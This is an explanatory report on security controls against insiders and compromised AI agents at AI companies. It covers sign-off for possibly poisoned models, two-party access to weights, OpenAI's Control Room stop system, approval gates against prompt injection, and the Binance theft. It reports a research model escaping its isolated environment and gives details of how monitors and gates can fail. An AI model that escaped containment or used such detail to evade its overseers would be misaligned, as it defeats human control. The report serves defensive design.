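Because the company can't verify training by comparing hashes, much depends on the decision to promote a model, that is, to put it into use by staff or customers. Banerjee considers several ways for an insider to get a poisoned model promoted, including breaking into the deployment system and replacing the stored weights, but the paper's best guess is that persuasion would be easiest. The insider would present the model as an improvement, perhaps with a new technique that really does make it more capable, and colleagues would gladly adopt it.

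Banerjee therefore recommends that several independent teams review and sign off each promotion, with a permanent record of their decisions and later audits by outsiders. The essay also suggests requiring several teams to work together to create any new main model. This should be less of a burden than it seems, because changing the main model takes so much work that companies already want broad agreement first.

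Each team needs to sign the hash of the exact checkpoint it examined. If the security team tests one checkpoint and the engineers then train the model a little further to fix a fault, the signature doesn't cover the new version. The teams should also do different work, so that they don't all rely on the same misleading test results. One might examine how the model was trained, and another might test its behaviour with questions the developers have never seen.

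OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the decision into stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

The review before employees use a model is important because the model then gains much more access. During research it runs in an isolated environment, but employees' versions can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before giving employees access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. Staff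 also look again at the alerts that monitoring raised while employees were using the model.

A single approval just before public release would come too late for some risks. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model that the company had no plans to release got out of its isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI strengthened its requirements after the incident. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. That would put a human decision during training, when hashes are least useful.

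OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can object to a model but can't block it, whereas a missing signature would block it under the sign-off that Banerjee proposes. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group may examine the decision at each stage and that a committee of the board oversees the process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. Having to overrule colleagues may make the leaders hesitate.

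### Valid provenance for a harmful model

Provenance can prove who approved a model and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model is safe. SLSA states that it does not address producers who deliberately make malicious software. Jia Tan, for example, could have built the backdoored version of xz on a Level 3 platform and received an accurate, correctly signed record. SLSA also does not address approvers who are honest but mistaken.

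The problem is worse for models. A reviewer who suspects a program can search its source code for the harmful lines, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned training data is hard to detect in the finished model. Suppose a company approves a dataset containing 250 poisoned documents that nobody noticed. The training code runs as written, the teams sign the checkpoint they tested, and every server confirms that it has loaded the right weights. None of these checks catches the backdoor, because it was already in the model the teams approved.

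Like the transformation logs kept for training data, provenance records can help trace a backdoor once someone discovers it, but only if the company still has them. Google keeps the source code behind its programs for at least 18 months. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical attack on a coding model, the company finds the backdoor about nine months after release, but the poisoned text entered the training data well before that.

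## Shared control of access to model weights and production systems

Comparing hashes can't detect that someone has copied a model's weights, so a company also has to control who can reach the machines that hold them. Engineers sometimes need to log in to those machines, for example to find out why a server keeps crashing. Logging in to production systems, the ones that serve customers, may also let an engineer change a live service without going through the repository. Two-party control of access means nobody can start a login session on any of these machines alone.

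### From request to expiry

Suppose 20 engineers maintain the servers that run an AI company's model, and one of them, Maya, has to investigate a crash. Under two-party control, none of the engineers has standing access, or permission that is always on. Maya's account can't reach the servers until she requests access and a colleague approves it.

Her request states which server and permission she needs, for how long, and why. A link to the crash report lets the colleague check that the crash happened. The colleague also checks that the reason fits the permission, since investigating a crash would justify reading error logs but not copying the weights. Both confirm with a hardware key, a small device that its owner has to touch, so an intruder who has only their passwords can't impersonate either of them.

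The access system then issues a credential that works only for Maya, on that server, with those permissions, for one hour. It records the session and stores the recording where she can't edit it. When the credential expires, the system has to close open connections as well as refuse new ones, or Maya could stay logged in for days. It also has to stop her from creating accounts or keys during the session, since she could use them to return without approval.

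Twenty permanent permissions add up to 3,360 hours of access a week. If the team needs only ten one-hour sessions a week, temporary access cuts that to ten hours, or 0.3% of the original total. An intruder who steals an engineer's password will therefore rarely find access already active and will usually have to ask a colleague for it. Temporary access helps much less against a dishonest engineer, who can wait for a real crash and submit a truthful request.

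### Approving a login or each command

Maya's colleague approves an hour of access for her without knowing which commands she will run. A stricter system requires approval of each command before it runs.

| Attack | One approval per session | Approval of each command |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder requests access with a stolen account | Stopped if the colleague doubts the request | Stopped if the colleague doubts the request or a later command |
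| An engineer gets access for a real repair, then tries to copy the weights | Not stopped, though the recording may reveal it | Stopped if the approver recognises the command |
| An intruder takes over a session that is already open | Not stopped | Stopped if the commands don't fit the repair |
| An engineer runs a script with a harmful step hidden inside | Not stopped | Stopped only if the approver reads the script and the system runs that exact version |
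| The approver is an accomplice | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Someone reads the weights directly from the hardware | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Having a second person approve every command takes a lot of time. If an engineer types 100 commands in a one-hour session and a colleague needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checks take 50 minutes. By the fortieth command, the colleague may be approving without reading. A sensible compromise is to let harmless commands run freely and require a colleague's approval only when someone tries to copy weights, change permissions or switch off session recording.

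A company can also make some commands impossible. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting model weights from theft, notes that most work with weights doesn't require flexible access to the whole file. Engineers can use a copy-resistant interface instead. It might let Maya send the model test questions and see how much memory it uses, but not download the weights.

The size of the weight files also makes them harder to steal. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the company limits outgoing data from the server to 10 megabytes a second, copying everything would take about 56 hours. A thief with a one-hour session could take less than 2% of the model before needing another approval.

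### Splitting a decryption key

Encrypting the stored weights makes a stolen file useless without the key, but if one person holds the whole key, an attacker with the file has to compromise only that person. Shamir's method, described earlier, lets a company divide the key among several people.

Suppose a company makes a 2-of-3 split of a tiny key, the number 7. It picks a secret random step, say 3. Ana's piece is the key plus one step, Ben's is the key plus two steps and Carla's is the key plus three. The sums wrap round at 11, as hours do at 12, so Ana gets 10, Ben gets 2 (13 minus 11) and Carla gets 5 (16 minus 11).

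Ana and Ben can recover the key by comparing their pieces. Going from 10 to 2 takes a step of 3, because 10 plus 3 is 13, which wraps round to 2. The key is one step back from Ana's 10, which is 7. Any other pair can do a similar calculation. Ana alone knows only that the key plus the step makes 10. The step could be any number from 0 to 10, and each would give a different key, so she learns nothing about the key from her piece. A real key can be 78 digits long, which is far too long to guess.

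When the holders of a split key combine their pieces, the whole key exists on one machine, and anyone who copies it can decrypt the weights from then on without the holders' approval. To avoid this, the company can keep the key inside a hardware device that counts approvals and decrypts data without revealing the key, as ICANN does with its signing key. Another option is threshold cryptography, in which each holder's computer does part of the decryption and nobody ever assembles the key.

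When a holder leaves, the company should pick a new step and issue new pieces. New pieces don't combine with old ones, but two old pieces still reveal the key, so the remaining holders must destroy their old ones.

Splitting a decryption key between two people suits backups and other copies that are rarely opened. It is impractical for a live service in which hundreds of servers may restart in a day, because the keyholders can't approve every restart. A live service needs a program that automatically releases the key to any server that proves it is running approved software. The server also has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so unless the hardware protects its memory, someone who controls the machine may be able to read the weights from memory.

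### What Anthropic and RAND recommended

In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic argued that two-party control should cover every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. Nobody would have persistent access to the most important production systems. Employees would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic said large technology companies already worked this way and that even young AI companies could. It said it was still implementing the practice itself.

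Anthropic published more specific plans in October 2024, but they concentrated on weights. They combined multi-party authorization with mandatory code review to remove persistent, high-privilege access. Anyone who wanted temporary access would need a hardware key, a justification and another employee's approval. The company also planned to use decoys, including fake model weights, to expose intruders. It called the plans non-binding.

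RAND's 2024 report is the main outside standard for this kind of security. It defines five security levels, from Level 1, which should stop amateurs, to Level 5, which should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Insiders become a central concern at Level 3 (SL3): "a key goal of SL3 is reducing the risks from insider threats", according to a passage from the report quoted in Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The measures at that level include the copy-resistant interfaces described above.

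RAND based its benchmarks largely on interviews with 32 experts, including two specialists in insider threats, and the experts sometimes disagreed significantly. The levels are therefore informed judgements about which defences should work, and RAND did not test them against real insiders. They cover only theft, so a company could meet Level 3 and still let one engineer alter the weights. A separate RAND guide to AI security recommends encrypting weights, restricting access by role and checking hashes, but its table of controls for weights doesn't include approval by a second person.

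### What the companies have committed to

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections regardless of what its competitors do. When Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025, it said they comprised more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to model weights. The policy allows the details to change as long as the protections stay at least as strong, so it doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will keep two-party authorization.

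Anthropic also plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. This would detect misuse rather than prevent it. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments.

The policy's most demanding recommendation on insiders is for the industry, and applies once AI can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic says a developer should then make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. Ordinary two-party control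 might not be enough, since a chief executive could order two engineers to approve the same request.

Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own because, it argues, if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. The argument about competition is serious for expensive measures that slow research, but weaker for two-party control, which Anthropic said in 2023 that small companies could afford.

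OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same topic more briefly. OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls, and gives multi-party approval as an example of these controls. The framework doesn't specify how many people must approve or which actions need approval. OpenAI lists screening and training for employees and contractors, monitoring for unusual activity, and running models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections as defences against insiders.

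OpenAI's earlier post, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, describes giving research workloads only the permissions they need. It also describes an internal service, AccessManager, that required multi-party approval for access to storage containing weights and made that access expire unless someone renewed it. This closely resembles Maya's case. After a research model got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had reconfigured its research environment to reduce standing privileges, which implies that some had remained.

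Google DeepMind bases its security goals on RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended Level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, Level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and Level 4 for models that could automate it. RAND makes insiders a central concern only from Level 3, so the framework recommended its strongest protection against them based on a model's ability to do AI research. Separately, Google's Binary Authorization system limits what one employee can deploy.

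### Whether Anthropic's standard covers insiders and cloud partners

Anthropic's May 2025 promise to protect model weights did not cover sophisticated insiders. Its policy had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats covered by the ASL-3 Security Standard. On 14 May, Anthropic changed a footnote to extend the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic's policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone with persistent access to systems that process model weights, or someone who could request time-limited access to them. Two-party control is meant to restrain these people. Anthropic could therefore operate the control without committing under the standard to stop a determined engineer who was entitled to use it. The standard still covered "basic" insider risk, from people with no such access.

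In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy in another way. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Anthropic's model, Claude, in their data centres. Habryka wrote that a corporate espionage team at one of them, with support from a senior executive, could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and extract the weights. The policy listed such teams among the attackers it covered. Habryka thought the arrangement contradicted what Anthropic had promised, but he didn't think it was especially reckless.

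Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partners. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, replied that the May footnote excluded this threat from the policy. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft. At the time, his main concern about Claude was misuse by individuals and small terrorist groups, and he thought theft by a cloud company would add little to that risk.

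Much of the argument was about what "insider" meant. Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors too, and said everyone he had asked outside the company agreed. Karnofsky pointed to a definition from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, that he thought supported a broader reading. Habryka estimated the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, compared with the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

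In that reply, Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorized access to weights, but the policy referred to access to systems that process them. A data centre technician may have physical access to such a system without permission to see anything on it. Karnofsky said that even after asking around he wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the policy that way. If the exception covers only people authorized to access the weights, the standard requires Anthropic to be well protected against technicians who aren't. Karnofsky's impression was that it was, although he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

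Another participant defended the cloud companies' technology. Amazon's Nitro System, which runs its cloud servers, gives Amazon's own staff no way to read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He also cited an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to resist such attacks, which he took to imply that existing ones fell short.

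Habryka guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think attempting the theft worth the risk within a year. One critic objected that the theft would be a felony and that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's executives had taken comparable risks when they cheated on emissions tests.

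Habryka had the better argument about the wording, and Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer version. Neither side published evidence that would settle whether the machines are secure. That question still matters under version 3.4, because Anthropic promises there to maintain the ASL-3 protections. An approval system run by Anthropic can block only people who have to go through it. A technician can open a server without submitting a request, so protection has to come from the hardware and the cloud company's own rules.

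### Who may halt a running job

After the failures of summer 2026, OpenAI built a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system as connected to every research job in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a system at OpenAI in which one model monitors another's reasoning and actions. If the monitoring model finds a problem, it can raise an alert or, if the risk is serious enough, pause the job itself. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that produces the output checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take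 up to 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

Automated monitoring can therefore stop a job without waiting for a quorum. 日本時事新聞 adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. When a person has to decide, the wait can be much longer than 35 seconds. OpenAI's procedure, as described in August, aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring surfaced concerning activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A job could run for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, so stopping it automatically saves far more time than shortening the 35 seconds would.

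The August rule also sensibly lets a job keep running only if the teams show that nothing is wrong. They don't have to agree that there is a problem before stopping it, so a slow or absent colleague doesn't give the model more time.

Control Room is also designed to fail safely. If it breaks down or someone disables or tampers with it, the software blocks all output to the jobs it protects until service returns. An attacker therefore can't free a model by disabling Control Room, but could interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research by attacking this one system. That risk is reasonable for research, which can usually resume later. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's public services have a separate arrangement for taking models offline.

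Blocking further output from a model doesn't undo what it has already done. If an agent has started a program on another machine, that program may keep running until someone stops it too. Restarting a halted job should still require the full quorum discussed earlier.

### What outsiders have checked, and what approval costs

OpenAI says outside assessments of its security include a SOC 2 Type II audit and ISO 27001 certification. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether a company's chosen controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification shows that a company manages information security according to an international standard. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential. The public can't tell from the existence of these assessments whether reading model weights requires two people's approval.

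In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, outside researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Such scoring can reveal vague or missing commitments, but a company could score well and still leave standing access in place. An outside tester could check more directly by using an ordinary engineer's account to try to reach the weights without a colleague's approval, then publishing the result.

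There is little public evidence on how much researcher time these controls take. OpenAI said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't quantify the time lost. It did estimate that automated monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, but this excludes the time people spend requesting or approving access.

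Suppose a company handles 100 access requests a day and a colleague spends three minutes checking each one, for a total of five hours. If each engineer also waits 15 minutes for an answer and can do nothing else meanwhile, the waiting takes another 25 hours. Paying someone to be on call to answer requests quickly could therefore save more time than shortening the checks.

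## Approval gates on an AI agent's actions

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in a day, so approving its login once would give it almost as much freedom as standing access. A company can instead put an approval gate on the actions themselves, which blocks certain actions until someone else approves them. The gate is part of the governance layer, which controls whether a proposed action may go ahead.

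An attacker targeting an agent that issues refunds for an online shop might steal an employee's key and use it to send the agent a request. Or they might write an instruction into a complaint that the agent will read, an attack called indirect prompt injection. In the second attack, the agent submits the refund request under its own identity, without any outsider logging in.

### What a valid login leaves open

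A valid login shows whose account sent a request but not whether the request is legitimate. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, points out that a valid login also doesn't show whether the request's details still match what someone approved.

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they can still allow an action that someone should have reviewed first. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund below the limit passes the permission check even if the company wanted a manager to review that particular refund first. The paper therefore separates three questions: who the agent is, what it may access, and whether a particular action should happen now.

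Kaul and colleagues answer the third question by combining the agent's permissions with its owner's written rules and a description of what the action would change. The strictest result applies, so a manager's approval can't raise a refund above the agent's limit. They place prompt injection outside their framework's scope. The rules would block an injected refund that broke one of them, but would allow a fraudulent refund that satisfied them all.

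### Why the gate sits outside the model

The easiest gate to add is an instruction in the system prompt that tells the model to ask before doing anything dangerous. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested such an instruction on three models from different developers. The models allowed dangerous operations in 78% of their decisions about them. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone could grant its own request. When Jing repeated the same case, the answers agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

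A model reads the company's instructions and the attacker's text together and can't reliably tell which to obey. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) presents a security design for agents that manage servers. Narasimha therefore assumes that the attacker already controls the agent and asks what the surrounding software would still prevent.

This approach is much older than language models. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force described a reference monitor, a component that checks attempts by users or programs to reach files or other resources. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to check every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

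For an AI agent, the first requirement means that it can't edit the gate, its rules or its log, and the second means that it can't hold the credentials for the systems the gate protects. If the refund agent had the payment system's password, an attacker could inject an instruction to log in directly and skip the gate. The gate should keep the password and use it for the agent only on actions that pass. A company also has to close every other route to the same system. He and Yu list direct programming interfaces, remote sessions, sub-agents and tokens inherited from other programs among the routes to check. Narasimha adds a second check at the server that carries out the changes, which still applies if an agent steals a token and bypasses the gate.

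Jing's system, with 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, comes close to the third requirement, but testing still found four defects that design review had missed. One made part of the gate crash whenever it ran. The gate treated each crash as a refusal, so it appeared stricter than intended rather than broken.

### One request, from proposal to log

Suppose Priya, an engineer at the shop, has moved its orders to a new production database and asks an agent to delete the old one. If the agent deletes the wrong database, the shop goes offline.

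The agent submits a typed proposal, a form with fixed fields for the action, the database's permanent identifier, its current version and the requester. With fixed fields, the gate does not have to interpret a free-form command, which could be written in many ways. Because names can change hands, as they did in the npm flaw described earlier, He and Yu's design uses the permanent identifier to tell a database from a later one created under the same name.

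Next, the gate checks the proposal against written rules. Narasimha's version checks the arguments as well as the type of action, because changing the number of running copies of a program is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the program down. The gate also checks that Priya has permission to delete the database herself, because otherwise she could use the agent to exceed her own authority. It then refuses the action, allows it or, as in this case, holds it for approval.

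The approver must be someone other than Priya or the agent. The gate ignores any claim from the agent that a manager has already agreed, since an attacker could have written it. Tom, the engineer on call, logs in separately and sees who made the request, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the effects. The gate should generate the preview itself, because a compromised agent could describe the live database as the old one. If nobody responds within a fixed time, Jing's gate refuses the request.

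Tom's approval produces a signed record, which He and Yu call a grant. It covers this action on this version of this database, works at one gateway (the program that carries out approved actions) and expires. When the agent presents the grant, the gateway compares it with the request and marks it as used. The gateway then obtains a credential that works only on the database system, confirms that the rules haven't changed in the meantime and sends the command. Finally, the database should check its own version and refuse the command if that version has changed since Tom looked.

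Finally, the system logs the proposal, the decision, the grant and the result. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a log in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the earlier ones, so anyone who checks the log can detect later alterations. Like build provenance, the log can prove who approved an action but not that the approval was wise.

Logs can also lose entries without any attack. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, about 10% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs 31% disappeared. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses, but each write then took about four and a half times as long.

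A company should test the whole approval sequence before relying on it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) recommends automatic tests to confirm that the agent stops before changing anything, and that it behaves correctly after a rejection as well as after an approval. Teams can easily forget to test rejection, because demonstrations usually end with an approval.

### Substituted parameters, reused approvals and uncertain retries

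He and Yu designed the grant to prevent three kinds of failure. In the first, an agent gets approval for one action and uses it for another. For example, an agent with permission to take a test server out of service might use that permission in a request that names a production database server. The gateway refuses the request because the grant covers only the test server.

The approval must also cover the content of anything the agent will run. An early version of Jing's gate checked the description of an action but not the file that would carry it out. In two of seven tests, a file altered after approval ran and deleted a decoy Jing had put there. After Jing fixed the flaw, none of the seven altered files ran. In a larger set of tests, rechecking the file just before it ran raised the share of such changes the system blocked from 61% to 90%.

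The second failure is reuse of an approval. If Tom approves a $500 refund and the agent can present his approval 20 times, the shop pays out $10,000. Marking the approval as used prevents this if there is only one gateway, but two gateways might each check their own records at the same moment and find the approval unused. KedgeFlow therefore keeps one shared record, which a gateway checks and updates in a single indivisible step. In tests by He and Yu, 6,560 attempts were made to use 82 permissions, many of them simultaneously, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each permission.

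The third failure occurs when a reply is lost. For example, the connection may drop after the gateway sends the refund but before the payment system replies. Retrying could refund the customer twice, while treating the first attempt as successful could leave the customer with no refund. KedgeFlow records the outcome as unknown and keeps the approval marked as used, so someone has to find out whether the refund went through before anyone issues a new approval.

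That is safe but slow, and the answer may never arrive. Where the payment system supports it, it is better to attach a unique key to each request, as Song recommends for work that one agent hands to another. The payment system can then recognise and ignore a repeat, so retrying is harmless.

He and Yu ran their tests on one computer, with a simulated target and a scripted agent. The results show that the logic works, but not that it would survive a crash in a busy production system. This kind of gate also blocks all new actions while the shared record is unavailable.

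Single-use approvals cannot prevent some mistakes. In one test, He and Yu deliberately wrote a lax policy, and the gateway carried out a harmful action that the policy allowed. If two managers separately approve the same refund, the gateway receives two valid grants and pays twice. Individually sensible approvals can also be dangerous in combination. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three machines and needs at least two. If two agents each get permission to take a different machine offline and both go ahead, the service fails. Preventing this requires a shared reservation system, which KedgeFlow doesn't yet have.

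### Which actions need approval

Asking a person to approve every action an AI agent takes would be too slow, as it would be for every command an engineer types during a login session. If an agent makes 1,000 requests a day and each takes three minutes to approve, approving them all would take 50 hours, while approving only the ten riskiest would take half an hour.

Narasimha sorts actions by how much they can change and where. In the table, staging means a rehearsal copy of the live system.

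| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

Under these rules, the gate would refuse Priya's request outright. The agent could still propose the deletion as an edit to the company's configuration files, which a colleague would review like any other code change. This is a sensible default because the review leaves a record and the agent never needs permission to delete a production database.

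None of Narasimha's tiers requires more than one approver. A single approver is enough to stop a compromised agent, but not an attacker who has also taken over the approver's account. A company that does let agents delete production data, send large payments or change the gate's own rules should add a tier that requires several approvals, such as the 2-of-3 gate described earlier.

An attacker can get around tiers based on single actions by splitting a large action into small ones. If refunds under $100 need no approval, 1,000 refunds of $99 would pay out $99,000 without approval. Narasimha therefore also limits how many changes each agent can make in a given period and how much money it can spend. These limits also help when an agent makes a mistake. If it keeps restarting a program when the problem lies elsewhere, it will reach its limit and a person will take over.

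The automatic tier for reading also needs care, since an agent that reads customer records can leak them. Narasimha cites a rule, popularised by Simon Willison and formalised by Meta, that covers what an agent can do over a whole session. Serious harm usually requires the agent to read untrusted text, have access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and be able to send information out or change something. An agent that reads customers' emails and internal records might therefore need approval to send any message outside the company, even though sending a message is normally harmless.

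### Separate authorities for separate facts

Before Tom approves deleting the old database, he needs to know that the shop no longer uses it. He might take Priya's word for it, or the agent's. In Salfeld-Nebgen's attestation model, the gate collects such facts from whoever is in a position to know them. The approach comes from institutions. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a different authority.

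In the computer version, the agent first declares the action it proposes to take. The gate replies with a random identifier for that request and a list of the facts it requires. The agent sends the identifier to a separate service for each fact. If the service confirms the fact, it signs a statement containing the identifier and an expiry time. The agent delivers the statements to the gate but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the services' signing keys. The gate checks that every statement is present, genuine, current and tied to this request, and then applies fixed rules to the facts.

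Salfeld-Nebgen's main example is an agent that tries to deploy new software. A testing service confirms that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code. A review service confirms that two people approved the code and that no comments remain unresolved, and a security scanner confirms that it found no serious vulnerabilities. Deployment requires all of these confirmations, so two careless reviewers can't get untested code deployed.

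Priya's request could work the same way. A backup service would confirm that it had a copy it could restore, and a traffic monitor would confirm that no program had used the database for 30 days. If an injected instruction had changed the target to the live database, the traffic monitor would not sign, however convincing the agent's explanation was.

A failed check must not count as a favourable answer. If the traffic monitor can't reach the database, it will find no traffic even if there is some. Song argues that an agent should then stop or ask a person, and that software should never report a failed lookup as zero.

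With attestation, each service checks something different and the gate requires an attestation from every service, whereas a 2-of-3 quorum accepts approval from any two people. The services rely on different information, which reduces the risk of a shared mistake. But any one of them can hold up the action, as in a 2-of-2 gate.

The gate is vulnerable to a dishonest or compromised service because it can verify who signed a statement but not whether the statement is true. If only the traffic monitor would detect that the database is in use, an attacker who compromises the monitor can defeat that check. A true statement can also become false before the action happens, so each one expires. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the model doesn't detect an agent that pursues a harmful goal through a series of individually legitimate actions. Collecting the statements also takes time, so the method suits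 rare, serious actions better than routine ones.

### How much a gate stopped in tests

Jing's September 2026 study is one of the few to measure what a gate adds. It compared several versions of a system on 117 harmful actions. With no gate, the system permitted 115 (98.3%). A simple gate that checked commands against rules reduced this to 51, and the full design, which also covered approvals and logging, reduced it to 36. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which restricts the files and other resources a program can reach, reduced it to nine (7.7%).

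The sandbox stopped 27 of the 106 actions that the complete system stopped, or about a quarter. Those 27 were three-quarters of the actions that got past the gate. A company that installed only the gate would have permitted about 31% of the harmful actions.

These figures count actions that the system permitted, and those for the version with the sandbox come from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing also ran some of the actions. Of the 66 that could test the sandbox, five (7.6%) took effect. This is close to the modelled rate, but the model had predicted that five other actions would take effect, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. More convincing evidence comes from a direct comparison, in which Jing ran 88 actions both with and without the sandbox. The sandbox blocked 45 that otherwise went through.

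The complete system also refused six of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had refused none of them. The sandbox blocked the six because it allowed changes in fewer places than the gate's rules did. Matching the two sets of rules should remove some of these refusals, although a company would need to avoid loosening the sandbox too far.

The study provides little evidence about the value of a second person, because its main results counted every action that the gate referred for human approval as permitted. An attentive approver might have stopped some of the remaining actions, but one who agreed to everything would have stopped none. Jing left out collusion between agents and compromised suppliers, and tested on a single Windows computer. The 7.7% therefore applies to one design under one set of attacks, and other companies shouldn't expect the same rate.

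### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, gave initial findings that the attacker appeared to have compromised an engineer's laptop, reached a container running one of Binance's services, and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. Binance had found no evidence that anyone had stolen the private keys that control its wallets.

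A fuller account followed on 3 November. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) reports that an engineer had downloaded a malicious coding test during a fake recruitment process. The attackers then moved between developers' devices until they reached a service that authorises wallet transactions. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance said internal AI tools had helped the attackers reach the devices of its wallet engineers. The company's report does not establish that an AI planned the theft or carried it out independently, and the investigation was still under way.

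Judging Binance's controls would require knowing which approvals a withdrawal needed and what the AI tool could do without any. The first statement covered neither and promised a technical post-mortem. It does suggest that the attackers did not need to steal the keys, because Binance's own systems carried out the withdrawals. The attackers either satisfied or bypassed any approvals that existed.

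The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the service could authorise a withdrawal alone, requiring a second approval from a system that the attackers couldn't reach might have stopped the theft. If withdrawals already needed approval from several engineers, the attackers may have controlled enough of their devices to supply every approval. In that case, moving the approvals to separate devices would help more than adding engineers with similar laptops.

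The same uncertainty applies to the AI tool. If it could install software or run commands on colleagues' computers, a gate on those actions might have slowed or exposed the attackers. If it only answered questions about Binance's internal systems, a gate on changes would have made no difference, and the company would have needed tighter limits on what the tool could read for each user.

Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the assets, less than half, had been frozen or intercepted, according to Makhana Mornings. A spending limit could give an exchange more time to react, even when every withdrawal looks valid. If the exchange's automated service could send no more than $50 million an hour, and raising the limit required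 approvals from people on a separate network, a thief would need more than five days to take $6.3 billion.

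## AI models as approvers

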